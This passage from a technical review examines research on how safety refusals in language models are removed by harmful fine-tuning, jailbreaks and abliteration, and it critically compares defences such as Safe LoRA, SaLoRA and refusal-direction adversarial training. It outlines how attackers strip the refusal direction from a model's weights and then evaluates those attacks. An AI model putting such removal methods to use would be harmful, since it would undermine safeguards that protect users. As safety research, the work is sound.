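The later updates came from training on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers. Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of each update that lies along the chosen directions. They compared the results with those from k randomly chosen directions of the alignment update and from directions of a random matrix.

GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5, and GSM8K measured their mathematical ability. The table shows how much of the full change in each score remained when only half of the directions were kept. For example, harmful training raised Llama 2's harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41. With only the strongest half of the directions, the score rose to 2.61, which is 52% of the full increase.

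| | Harmfulness kept, strongest half | Random half | Mathematics kept, strongest half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56% | 45% | 52% | 43% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 21% | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 69% | 43% | 57% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49% | 22% | 36% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44% | 28% | 29% | 0% |

The strongest directions did better than random ones for both kinds of learning in every model, so Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions affect behaviour in general rather than safety specifically.

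In four of the five models, the advantage over random directions was larger for harmfulness than for mathematics, so a weaker kind of specificity is still possible. The mathematics figures are imprecise, though, because training raised accuracy by only 7 to 23 percentage points and the published scores are rounded to whole points.

This experiment assumes that any safety subspace would lie among the strongest directions of the alignment update. Another experiment dropped that assumption and compared whole updates with one another. For each update, Ponkshe and colleagues took the fewest output directions that held a given share of its energy. They then measured how much two such sets overlapped:

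```
overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)
```

The columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the two sets of directions, and k₁ and k₂ are the number of directions in each. The overlap is 0 if every direction in one set is at right angles to every direction in the other, and 1 if one set lies inside the other. Two random sets in d dimensions have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, which can be high. For example, two planes in three dimensions that meet at a right angle have an overlap of 1/2, below the 2/3 expected by chance.

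All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair. The most similar pair was mathematics and harmful training when the alignment update served as the safety update, and mathematics and safety when the safety update came from safe responses alone. Comparing the updates layer by layer gave similar results, as did using DPO for the safety training.

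A complete reversal of the safety update would have an overlap of 1 with it, because changing an update's sign does not change its directions. The result therefore counts against the idea that harmful training simply reverses safety training.

This conclusion is limited because the mathematics and harmful updates both started from the finished assistant, while the alignment update started from the base model. The shared starting point may have increased the overlap between the mathematics and harmful updates, but it cannot explain why mathematics was closest to safety in the other comparison.

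The models trained only on safe responses were also not very safe. Llama 2's harmfulness score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for Meta's finished assistant. An update that teaches so few refusals may not reliably show where in the model refusal behavior is located.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations for two sets of harmful prompts with those for mathematics problems. Activations for the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those for the mathematics problems. The researchers take this as evidence against a separate safety subspace in the activations.

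But two groups of activations can span the same directions and still be easy to separate. Suppose 100 coordinates vary freely in both groups, and one more is always 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Both groups then span all 101 dimensions, so their subspaces overlap completely, but that one coordinate separates the groups perfectly. The overlap result is therefore compatible with the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found.

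### Safe LoRA

Several defences restrict fine-tuning by using a safety subspace, and their developers report success. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use the same difference between assistant and base model as Ponkshe and colleagues, and call it V. After someone has trained an adapter, Safe LoRA multiplies its update by

```
C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖
```

It does this only in layers where the result differs most from the original update. It needs no extra data or training. Hsu and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

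| Fine-tuning data | Attack success, ordinary adapter | With Safe LoRA | Usefulness, ordinary adapter | With Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.76% | 3.03% | 4.54 (MT-Bench) | 6.34 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.45% | 8.79% | 50.66% (ROUGE-1) | 49.79% |
| Alpaca | 86.67% | 6.67% | 5.06 (MT-Bench) | 5.62 |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

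The result for 100 harmful examples is less impressive than it looks, because deleting the adapter would have had the same effect. Hsu and colleagues applied the method to every adapted layer in this test, and the model returned almost exactly to its original scores of 3.03% for attack success and 6.31 on MT-Bench.

The formula makes it plausible that Safe LoRA nearly deletes the update. C multiplies the part of the update along each output direction of V by pᵢ‖V‖, where pᵢ is that direction's share of V's energy. A true projection would instead leave some directions unchanged and remove the others. If ‖V‖ were 2 and the energy were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, C would make the whole update about 2,000 times smaller. With the same ‖V‖, even the part along a direction with 5% of the energy would become ten times smaller.

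Hsu and colleagues also tried a true projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. With it, the model scored 1.18 out of 5 for harmfulness after training on 100 harmful examples, close to the 1.055 they got with C. But if V is square and has full rank, this formula equals the identity matrix and changes nothing. The matrices they adapted in Llama 2 are square, and Altaf found that real updates strictly have full rank. The improvement may therefore come from numerical error in inverting VᵀV, or from rounding that had lowered V's rank, rather than from a safety subspace.

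The summarisation result is stronger evidence that a defence can separate harmful learning from useful learning. Hsu and colleagues changed the update in only seven layers, about 11% of those they had adapted, and the model kept nearly all of its new skill. But their main experiments did not compare this with using a random subspace or treating seven random layers the same way, so it is unclear whether the choice of directions or layers mattered.

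The source of the subspace seems to matter little in some cases. Hsu and colleagues got very similar results when they replaced the base model with an assistant fine-tuned on harmful examples. *SafeMERGE* (2025) applied Safe LoRA to Qwen-2 and found that most projections were the same whether the subspace came from the base model or from a model trained on 500 safety examples.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues independently tested Safe LoRA on four models and four tasks with checkable answers. For each model and task, they chose the most accurate ordinary adapter from several settings and training lengths, then the most accurate Safe LoRA version and the safest one. Each cell below gives task accuracy, followed by the share of harmful answers.

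| | Ordinary adapter | Most accurate with Safe LoRA | Safest with Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% | 78.1% / 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |

Safe LoRA made the Qwen model both safer and more accurate on mathematics, but it made the larger Qwen model worse on both measures on science questions. The comparison was biased towards Safe LoRA, because its version was chosen for a low share of harmful answers and the ordinary adapter was not. The ordinary adapters had also done little damage to safety in these four cases, so Safe LoRA had little to repair.

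### Subspaces built from harmful requests

SaLoRA finds its subspace from activations instead of weight differences. Li and colleagues ran about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the model. For each adapted layer, they found the 32 output directions that these texts used most. A fixed matrix then removes these directions from the adapter's output:

```
adapter output = (I − UUᵀ)BAx
```

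The columns of U are the 32 directions, so the adapter cannot write to any of them. Li and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on Alpaca and measured the share of harmful answers:

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 47.8% |
| Ordinary adapter | 23.7% | 15.7% | 11.7% | 82.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 15.7% | 10.1% | 8.5% | 63.0% |
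| SaLoRA | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 31.7% |

SaLoRA gave the best protection in every model and did not seem to make learning harder. After training on commonsense questions, Llama-2-7B averaged 62.9% accuracy with SaLoRA and 59.2% with an ordinary adapter. With SaLoRA, it gave no harmful answers to the harmful prompts.

The restriction may not be the only reason. SaLoRA also starts its adapters from directions that matter for the new task. When Li and colleagues used the usual starting values instead, commonsense accuracy was lower than with ordinary adapters. In the Mistral model, SaLoRA reduced harmful answers to well below their original level, and preserving the old behaviour alone would not do that. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the prompts used to find the 32 directions.

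Kim and colleagues combine this idea with freezing. They rewrite each weight matrix in coordinates based on the activations that harmful requests and refusals produce. Freezing a coefficient in these coordinates prevents training from changing how strongly a particular output responds to one input direction. One frozen coefficient can therefore restrict thousands of ordinary weights without fixing any of them completely.

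*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) uses a related method that splits each weight matrix into components, freezes the ones that contribute most on harmful prompts, and trains adapters built from the ones that contribute least.

Kim and colleagues compared their method with ordinary freezing on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they trained on GSM8K:

| | Attack success | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
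| Nothing frozen | 20.78% | 41.17% |
| Important weights frozen | 9.17% | 40.41% |
| Important coefficients frozen in new coordinates | 6.90% | 38.99% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary freezing. The new coordinates lowered attack success by another 2.3 points, but also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. When Kim and colleagues also changed the coordinates for the layer's outputs, which adds no information about safety, attack success rose to between 8.2% and 8.4%, leaving an advantage of at most one point over ordinary freezing.

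Freezing 1% of the coefficients worked as well as freezing 10%, with attack success rates of 6.8% and 6.9%. A few coefficients may account for most of the safe behaviour, as the cause reading suggests. But changing coordinates also changes how Adam trains the model. A run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would show how much this matters.

### How both results can hold

A defence can work without a subspace that contains only safety, as long as it protects refusals more than it limits the new task. Kim and colleagues measured this on examples they had not used to build their coordinates. Their frozen coefficients covered 53% of the activation energy for safety examples and 36% for mathematics, compared with 32% and 29% for ordinary freezing. The overlap between safety and mathematics is large in both cases, which agrees with Ponkshe and colleagues, but the new coordinates favour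 safety somewhat more.

The defences also restrict training in different ways. When some weights are frozen, the others can still write to the directions that trigger refusals and cancel the frozen weights' contribution. SaLoRA blocks some of these directions in every layer it adapts. An adapter can still write to another direction that a later layer converts into a signal against refusing, but the most direct route is closed. This may be why SaLoRA protected refusals during Alpaca training and Wei and colleagues' freezing did not.

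Ponkshe and colleagues tested subspaces taken from weight updates, not from activations on harmful prompts as in SaLoRA. Their finding is therefore a more serious problem for Safe LoRA than for SaLoRA.

A similar difference explains an apparent conflict between the findings of Mou and colleagues and those of Ponkshe and colleagues. Mou and colleagues compared an adapter's safety update with the original weights and found it nearly orthogonal to them, more so than updates from code or finance data. Ponkshe and colleagues compared updates with each other. Two updates can both be nearly orthogonal to the strongest directions of the original weights and still overlap with each other.

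The purpose of the later training probably matters as well. Unlike benign data, harmful data rewards a model for answering harmful requests, and therefore for finding a way around a blocked direction. The main experiments on SaLoRA and on Kim and colleagues' method used only benign data, so the methods' success may not extend to deliberate attacks.

Even a very successful subspace defence would not establish the cause reading, because refusals depend on a small part of the activations under both readings. SaLoRA's results suggest this dependence, since its 32 directions are less than 1% of the 4,096 outputs of a typical layer in a 7B model.

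### The predictions that remain open

None of these experiments changed the rank of the safety update while keeping the refusals the same. Wei et al. and Ponkshe et al. studied updates that already existed, and the defences restrict only the later training. LoX amplifies the strongest directions of a safety update, which changes both the update's strength and its concentration, so it cannot isolate the effect of rank either.

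These experiments also did not compare refusals with an equally simple harmless habit. A fair comparison could teach the model a stock reply to one harmless topic, such as declining to discuss gardening, and then train it on data that never mentions gardening. This would resemble training on Alpaca, which contains few harmful requests and so weakens refusals mostly indirectly. A habit of ending every answer with a fixed phrase would be less comparable, because Alpaca's answers lack the phrase and would train the model directly against it.

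If the gardening habit lasted much longer than refusals despite an equally concentrated update, neither concentration nor simplicity could fully explain why refusals are fragile. Refusals might then be fragile partly because earlier training left the model more inclined to answer harmful requests than to discuss gardening. If the habit and the refusals disappeared equally fast, the result would fit both readings.

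Testing the prediction about richer behaviour requires adapters of the same rank that teach behaviours of different complexity. One adapter could teach a single stock refusal, and another could teach the model to handle the 15 types of jailbreak in Mou and colleagues' training data. If the two resulting models were otherwise matched and the one with richer training kept its plain refusals longer, low rank alone could not explain why the other lost them.

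## Whether spreading safety out makes it harder to remove

If refusals are easy to remove because they are concentrated, training that spreads them out should make them last longer. But LoX made refusals last longer by amplifying a few directions, which suggests that concentration is not the whole explanation. Other researchers have tried to spread safety out on purpose, for example by forcing up the rank of the safety update or by training a model to refuse without its usual components.

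Training that spreads safety out often changes what the model learns as well as where the model stores it. The symptom reading also predicts that a richer refusal will be harder to remove, as the table of predictions showed, so a gain in robustness favours the cause reading only if the refusals stayed the same.

### Forcing up the rank in a small network

In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura varied the rank directly, using a three-layer network with 128 hidden units instead of a language model. The network first learned to answer a yes-or-no question about four of its 20 inputs. It then had to learn a safety rule, which was to answer "no" whenever three other inputs were all above 1. Nakamura taught this rule by ordinary fine-tuning and by fine-tuning with an extra term that rewarded a higher-rank change to the activations.

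The test was to remove the strongest directions of that change and count how often the network still followed the rule. The rank column gives Nakamura's usual measure, the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the change's energy, as a share of 128.

| Pressure towards higher rank | Rank | Obeys, none removed | 20 removed | 40 removed | 80 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
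| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The first two rows fit the cause reading, because a higher rank went with much greater robustness, but the last three rows do not. All three of those networks had a rank of about 0.40, or 51 directions, but one still followed the rule after losing 40 directions and another almost never followed it. Stronger pressure also made the network worse at following the rule before any removal. Nakamura concludes that rank can help describe a trained network but is a poor target for training.

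Even the robust results may not mean that the rule survived. The correct answer to the original question is "no" half the time, so a network that had lost only the safety rule would still obey it on about half of the test inputs. But most scores after heavy removal are close to 0 or 1, and some are higher than before. With most of its directions gone, the network may give the same answer to every input. Accuracy on the original question after removal would show whether this happened, but Nakamura does not report it.

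### Three ways to teach refusals

Nguyen and colleagues trained all the weights of the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: supervised training on answers, supervised training that also included written reasoning about whether each request was harmful, and a form of preference training called ORPO. To see how concentrated the refusals were, they swapped the activations of individual components between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured how far each swap moved the model between refusing and complying, on a scale where 1 is a complete change.

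The first two columns give attack success rates on jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and on StrongREJECT, which here included both direct requests and jailbreaks. The third shows how often the model refused harmless but suspicious-looking requests from XSTest.

| | WildJailbreak (%) | StrongREJECT (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Main components affecting refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 | |
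| Supervised | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 | One attention head |
| With reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 | One MLP |
| Preference | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 | Several MLPs |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 | |
| Supervised | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 | Evenly spread |
| With reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 | A few MLPs |
| Preference | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 | Evenly spread |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 | |
| Supervised | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 | MLPs |
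| With reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 | MLPs |
| Preference | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 | MLPs |

How evenly refusal was spread across components did not predict how well a model resisted attack. In Gemma, supervised and preference training both spread refusal evenly, with effects of 0.24 to 0.47 for every component examined, but WildJailbreak prompts succeeded 44.2% of the time against one model and 3.4% against the other. In Llama, a single MLP had an effect of 0.90 after training with reasoning. That model was still far safer on StrongREJECT than the supervised model, whose strongest component had an effect of only 0.33, toward compliance.

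The preference runs also used different data. The other two methods used 16,000 everyday prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 safety prompts from BeaverTails. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every preferred one, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate set of 11,179 examples from BeaverTails, apparently without any Alpaca prompts. The preference models were therefore trained on nearly three times as many safety examples, along with harmful answers to avoid. This difference could explain much of the extra safety, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the data as matched.

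The two supervised methods are easier to compare because they used the same prompts. The symptom reading would predict the lower StrongREJECT rates with added reasoning, since training on reasoning taught the model more than training on a stock reply. But the added reasoning made little difference on WildJailbreak for Llama and Qwen.

### Spread-out refusals and small corrections

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether small edits could correct the models' behaviour, by adding a refusal direction to the models' activations or subtracting it from them. In Llama, a moderate addition reduced accuracy on a set of MMLU questions from around 30% to 4% or less. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, it lowered the WildJailbreak success rate from 36.0% to 17.2% and left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged. The supervised Qwen model's attack success rate fell from 32.8% to 5.6%, but its MMLU accuracy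 also fell, from 59% to 30%. Editing single attention heads had little effect in Gemma and made Llama produce repetitive text.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method gave a model all three properties they wanted: refusals spread over many components, safety that can be increased without making the model less capable, and behaviour that small edits can correct. The first and third tend to conflict, because if no small edit can remove a model's refusals, it will also be hard to remove only the unnecessary ones with a small edit.

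But the Gemma model with preference training came fairly close to having all three. Its refusals were evenly spread, and subtracting the refusal direction reduced unnecessary refusals from 31.6% to 20.4%. Jailbreak success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%, and MMLU accuracy stayed at 45%. The results come from three methods, three models of similar size and a single run of each steering test, so they are not strong evidence of a general three-way trade-off.

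### Using more attention heads

Huang and colleagues tried to spread safety over more attention heads in four chat models that already refused harmful requests. They trained each model on its own responses to 256 harmful instructions and to ordinary Alpaca instructions. On the harmful examples, they randomly switched off half the heads in every layer so that the model could not rely on a few particular heads.

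After this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the most important heads were removed. The models also resisted jailbreaks better. Before the training, the automated attack AutoDAN-HGA succeeded on 71% of harmful requests in Llama 2 and on all of them in the other three models. After it, the attack succeeded on 21% in Qwen2 and 0% to 2% in the other three. General ability and the rate of unnecessary refusals changed little.

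This experiment comes close to changing only how spread out safety is, because it trained the models on answers they already gave. But Huang and colleagues do not report a run with the same data and no heads switched off, so the extra training might account for some of the gain. The training lasted ten passes over the data, and training on refusals can make a model prefer them more strongly.

Switching off heads can strengthen refusals as well as spread them across heads. The method doubles the output of the remaining heads to keep the average total the same. Suppose four heads contribute equally to a refusal score, and the model refuses if the score is above 3. For the model to refuse with only one head left, that head's doubled contribution must be above 3, so each head must contribute more than 1.5 before doubling. With all four heads working, the score is then above 6, twice the threshold.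 Part of the robustness could come from this margin.

### Teaching fuller refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suggest that refusals are easy to remove because they are short and alike. ("Abliteration" means removing the refusal direction from a model's weights.) They trained three chat models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with longer refusals, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. They also included 5,711 ordinary instructions in the training data.

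They then removed the direction that weakened refusals most while keeping at least 70% of answers coherent.

| | Refusals before removal (%) | After removal (%) | Coherent answers after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, fuller refusals | 100.0 | 92.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fuller refusals | 100.0 | 90.9 | 98.7 |
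| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fuller refusals | 100.0 | 96.7 | 96.2 |

The protection is large, but it is consistent with both readings. Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that longer refusals spread the safety signal over more dimensions. They also taught the models a more complex behaviour, which should be harder to remove if the symptom reading is right. They mainly compare the trained models with the originals, which does not show how much of the gain would have come from training on the same requests with short refusals.

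The activation measurements do not settle why the fuller refusals survived removal. Removal reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests more in the original models than in those with fuller refusals, and Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as the reason the fuller refusals survived. But in Llama 2, the original model answered most harmful requests after removal even though the distance was still 83.3 units, compared with 61.0 in the model with fuller refusals.

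### Learning to refuse without the refusal direction

Another approach keeps the refusals short and removes the refusal direction during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, ReFAT, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, and reported that it made three models more robust to a range of attacks.

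Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used better controls in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. They trained rank-16 adapters on harmful requests with refusals and on ordinary conversations, with two possible additions to the training. One removed the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. The other required the model to refuse after the beginning of a harmful answer. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B with neither addition, one, or both.

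| Training | Refusal direction removed (%) | Harmful opening supplied (%) | GCG prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.5 | 86.8 | 24.0 |
| Refusals only | 83.5 | 82.7 | 62.0 |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 77.7 | 3.0 | 50.0 |
| Refusals without the direction | 0.0 | 83.7 | 50.0 |
| Both additions | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Each addition protected mainly against the attack it imitated, and only the combination worked well against GCG. The adapter's rank was capped at 16 throughout, so the cap does not explain the differences. The protection did not require longer refusals either. Training the model to refuse under an attack can therefore matter more than the rank limit or the wording of the answer, although Xie and colleagues did not measure how many directions the final updates used.

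Removing the refusal direction half the time also raised refusals of harmless requests, from 20.0% to 28.5% in a separate set of runs that all used harmful openings. The method protected Llama 2 only partly, since removing the direction after the full training still made the model answer 36.9% of harmful requests.

### Independent directions

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to build several independent ways of refusing into one model. In each of ten rounds, they found a refusal direction, removed it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without any of them. They trained it on its own earlier refusals, so the content of its answers changed little.

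A comparison version of the method removed only the newest direction in each round. In Llama-3-8B, both versions learned several directions that could cause refusals when added to the activations of harmless requests. But removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate from 0% to 97% in the comparison model, and only to 1% in the model with the full method.

Having several refusal directions was therefore not enough. Refusals survived only if the model could still refuse after losing the other directions, which fits the earlier argument about redundancy. The test favoured the full method, because its last round had trained the model to refuse without those same ten directions. But the full method also did better against jailbreak prompts, which did not use the ten directions. In Gemma 2 2B, these prompts succeeded about five times as often against the version that removed one direction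 at a time.

Rank-128 adapters worked about as well as full-parameter training, so building redundant refusals did not require a full-parameter update. The average attack success rate was 1.6% across five models and six prompt attacks. Latent adversarial training teaches a model to withstand harmful changes to its activations, without explicitly building separate refusal directions. Its average rate was 2.1%, which was not significantly different, but it made the models refuse more harmless requests.

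### Widespread changes that were easy to undo

Safety changes spread throughout a model are not always hard to remove. In an older study, Lee and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 less likely to produce toxic text. The training made small changes throughout the model, which together kept it from activating certain MLP vectors that promote toxic words. The vectors remained almost intact, and making a few of them easier to activate brought the toxicity back.

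*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* found this account incomplete and attributed most of the reduction in toxicity to shifts across many other neurons. This makes the change look even more widespread, but it also makes it less clear why such a narrow edit could undo it. The edit may have overridden the training rather than reversed it, much as forcing one neuron to an extreme value can turn off refusals in larger models. GPT-2 was not being trained to refuse requests, so the example shows only that a widespread update can be fragile.

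### Fine-tuning attacks

Most of these experiments tested prompts or component removal. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues tested fine-tuning attacks, and Xie and colleagues put them outside the scope of their work.

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of attack against seven defences on Llama-3.2-1B. The paper's own defence, also called INSEP, makes harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, so an attacker can't easily find that direction by comparing the two groups. It trains a rank-32 adapter to reduce the squared gap between the groups' averages, divided by the sum of their variances, while keeping the model's original refusals and answers.

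Another of the seven, AMRA, disguises the signal for refusal and adjusts the rest of the network to compensate, aiming to leave behaviour unchanged. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) reports that refusal scores after the refusal direction was removed were 2.16 points higher with AMRA in Llama-3-8B and 14.70 points higher in Gemma-2-9B. Neither AMRA nor INSEP necessarily spreads refusals over more components, but both change how the model represents refusal without teaching it a fuller reply.

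The table gives harm scores from 0 to 1, averaged over three training runs. The second column shows scores under the most damaging attack that removes refusal directions.

| Defence | 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning | Worst direction-removal attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 0.832 |
| INSEP | 0.717 | 0.146 |
| AMRA | 0.716 | 0.527 |
| ReFAT | 0.769 | 0.637 |
| ART (also trains refusal without the direction) | 0.762 | 0.049 |
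| Representation rerouting | 0.705 | 0.286 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.004 |
| Booster (designed against harmful fine-tuning) | 0.759 | 0.701 |

The defences differed greatly when the attack removed directions but hardly at all after fine-tuning, where four of the seven did worse than no defence. Latent adversarial training has the lowest score in the second column, but that score is misleading because the model refused every harmless test request after its directions were removed. ReFAT did worse than Yu and colleagues had reported. In five of the eight models Brugere and colleagues tested, its overall score for safety and usefulness was lower than with no defence. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its results.

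The defences that survived removal of the refusal direction had almost no advantage against fine-tuning attacks, which suggests that these attacks don't work mainly by disrupting that single direction. But 100 steps of harmful training may have been enough to overwhelm any defence in such a small model, even Booster, which was built to resist harmful fine-tuning. A shorter or benign attack would be more informative, since freezing weights in Llama 2 helped mainly against the shortest attacks.
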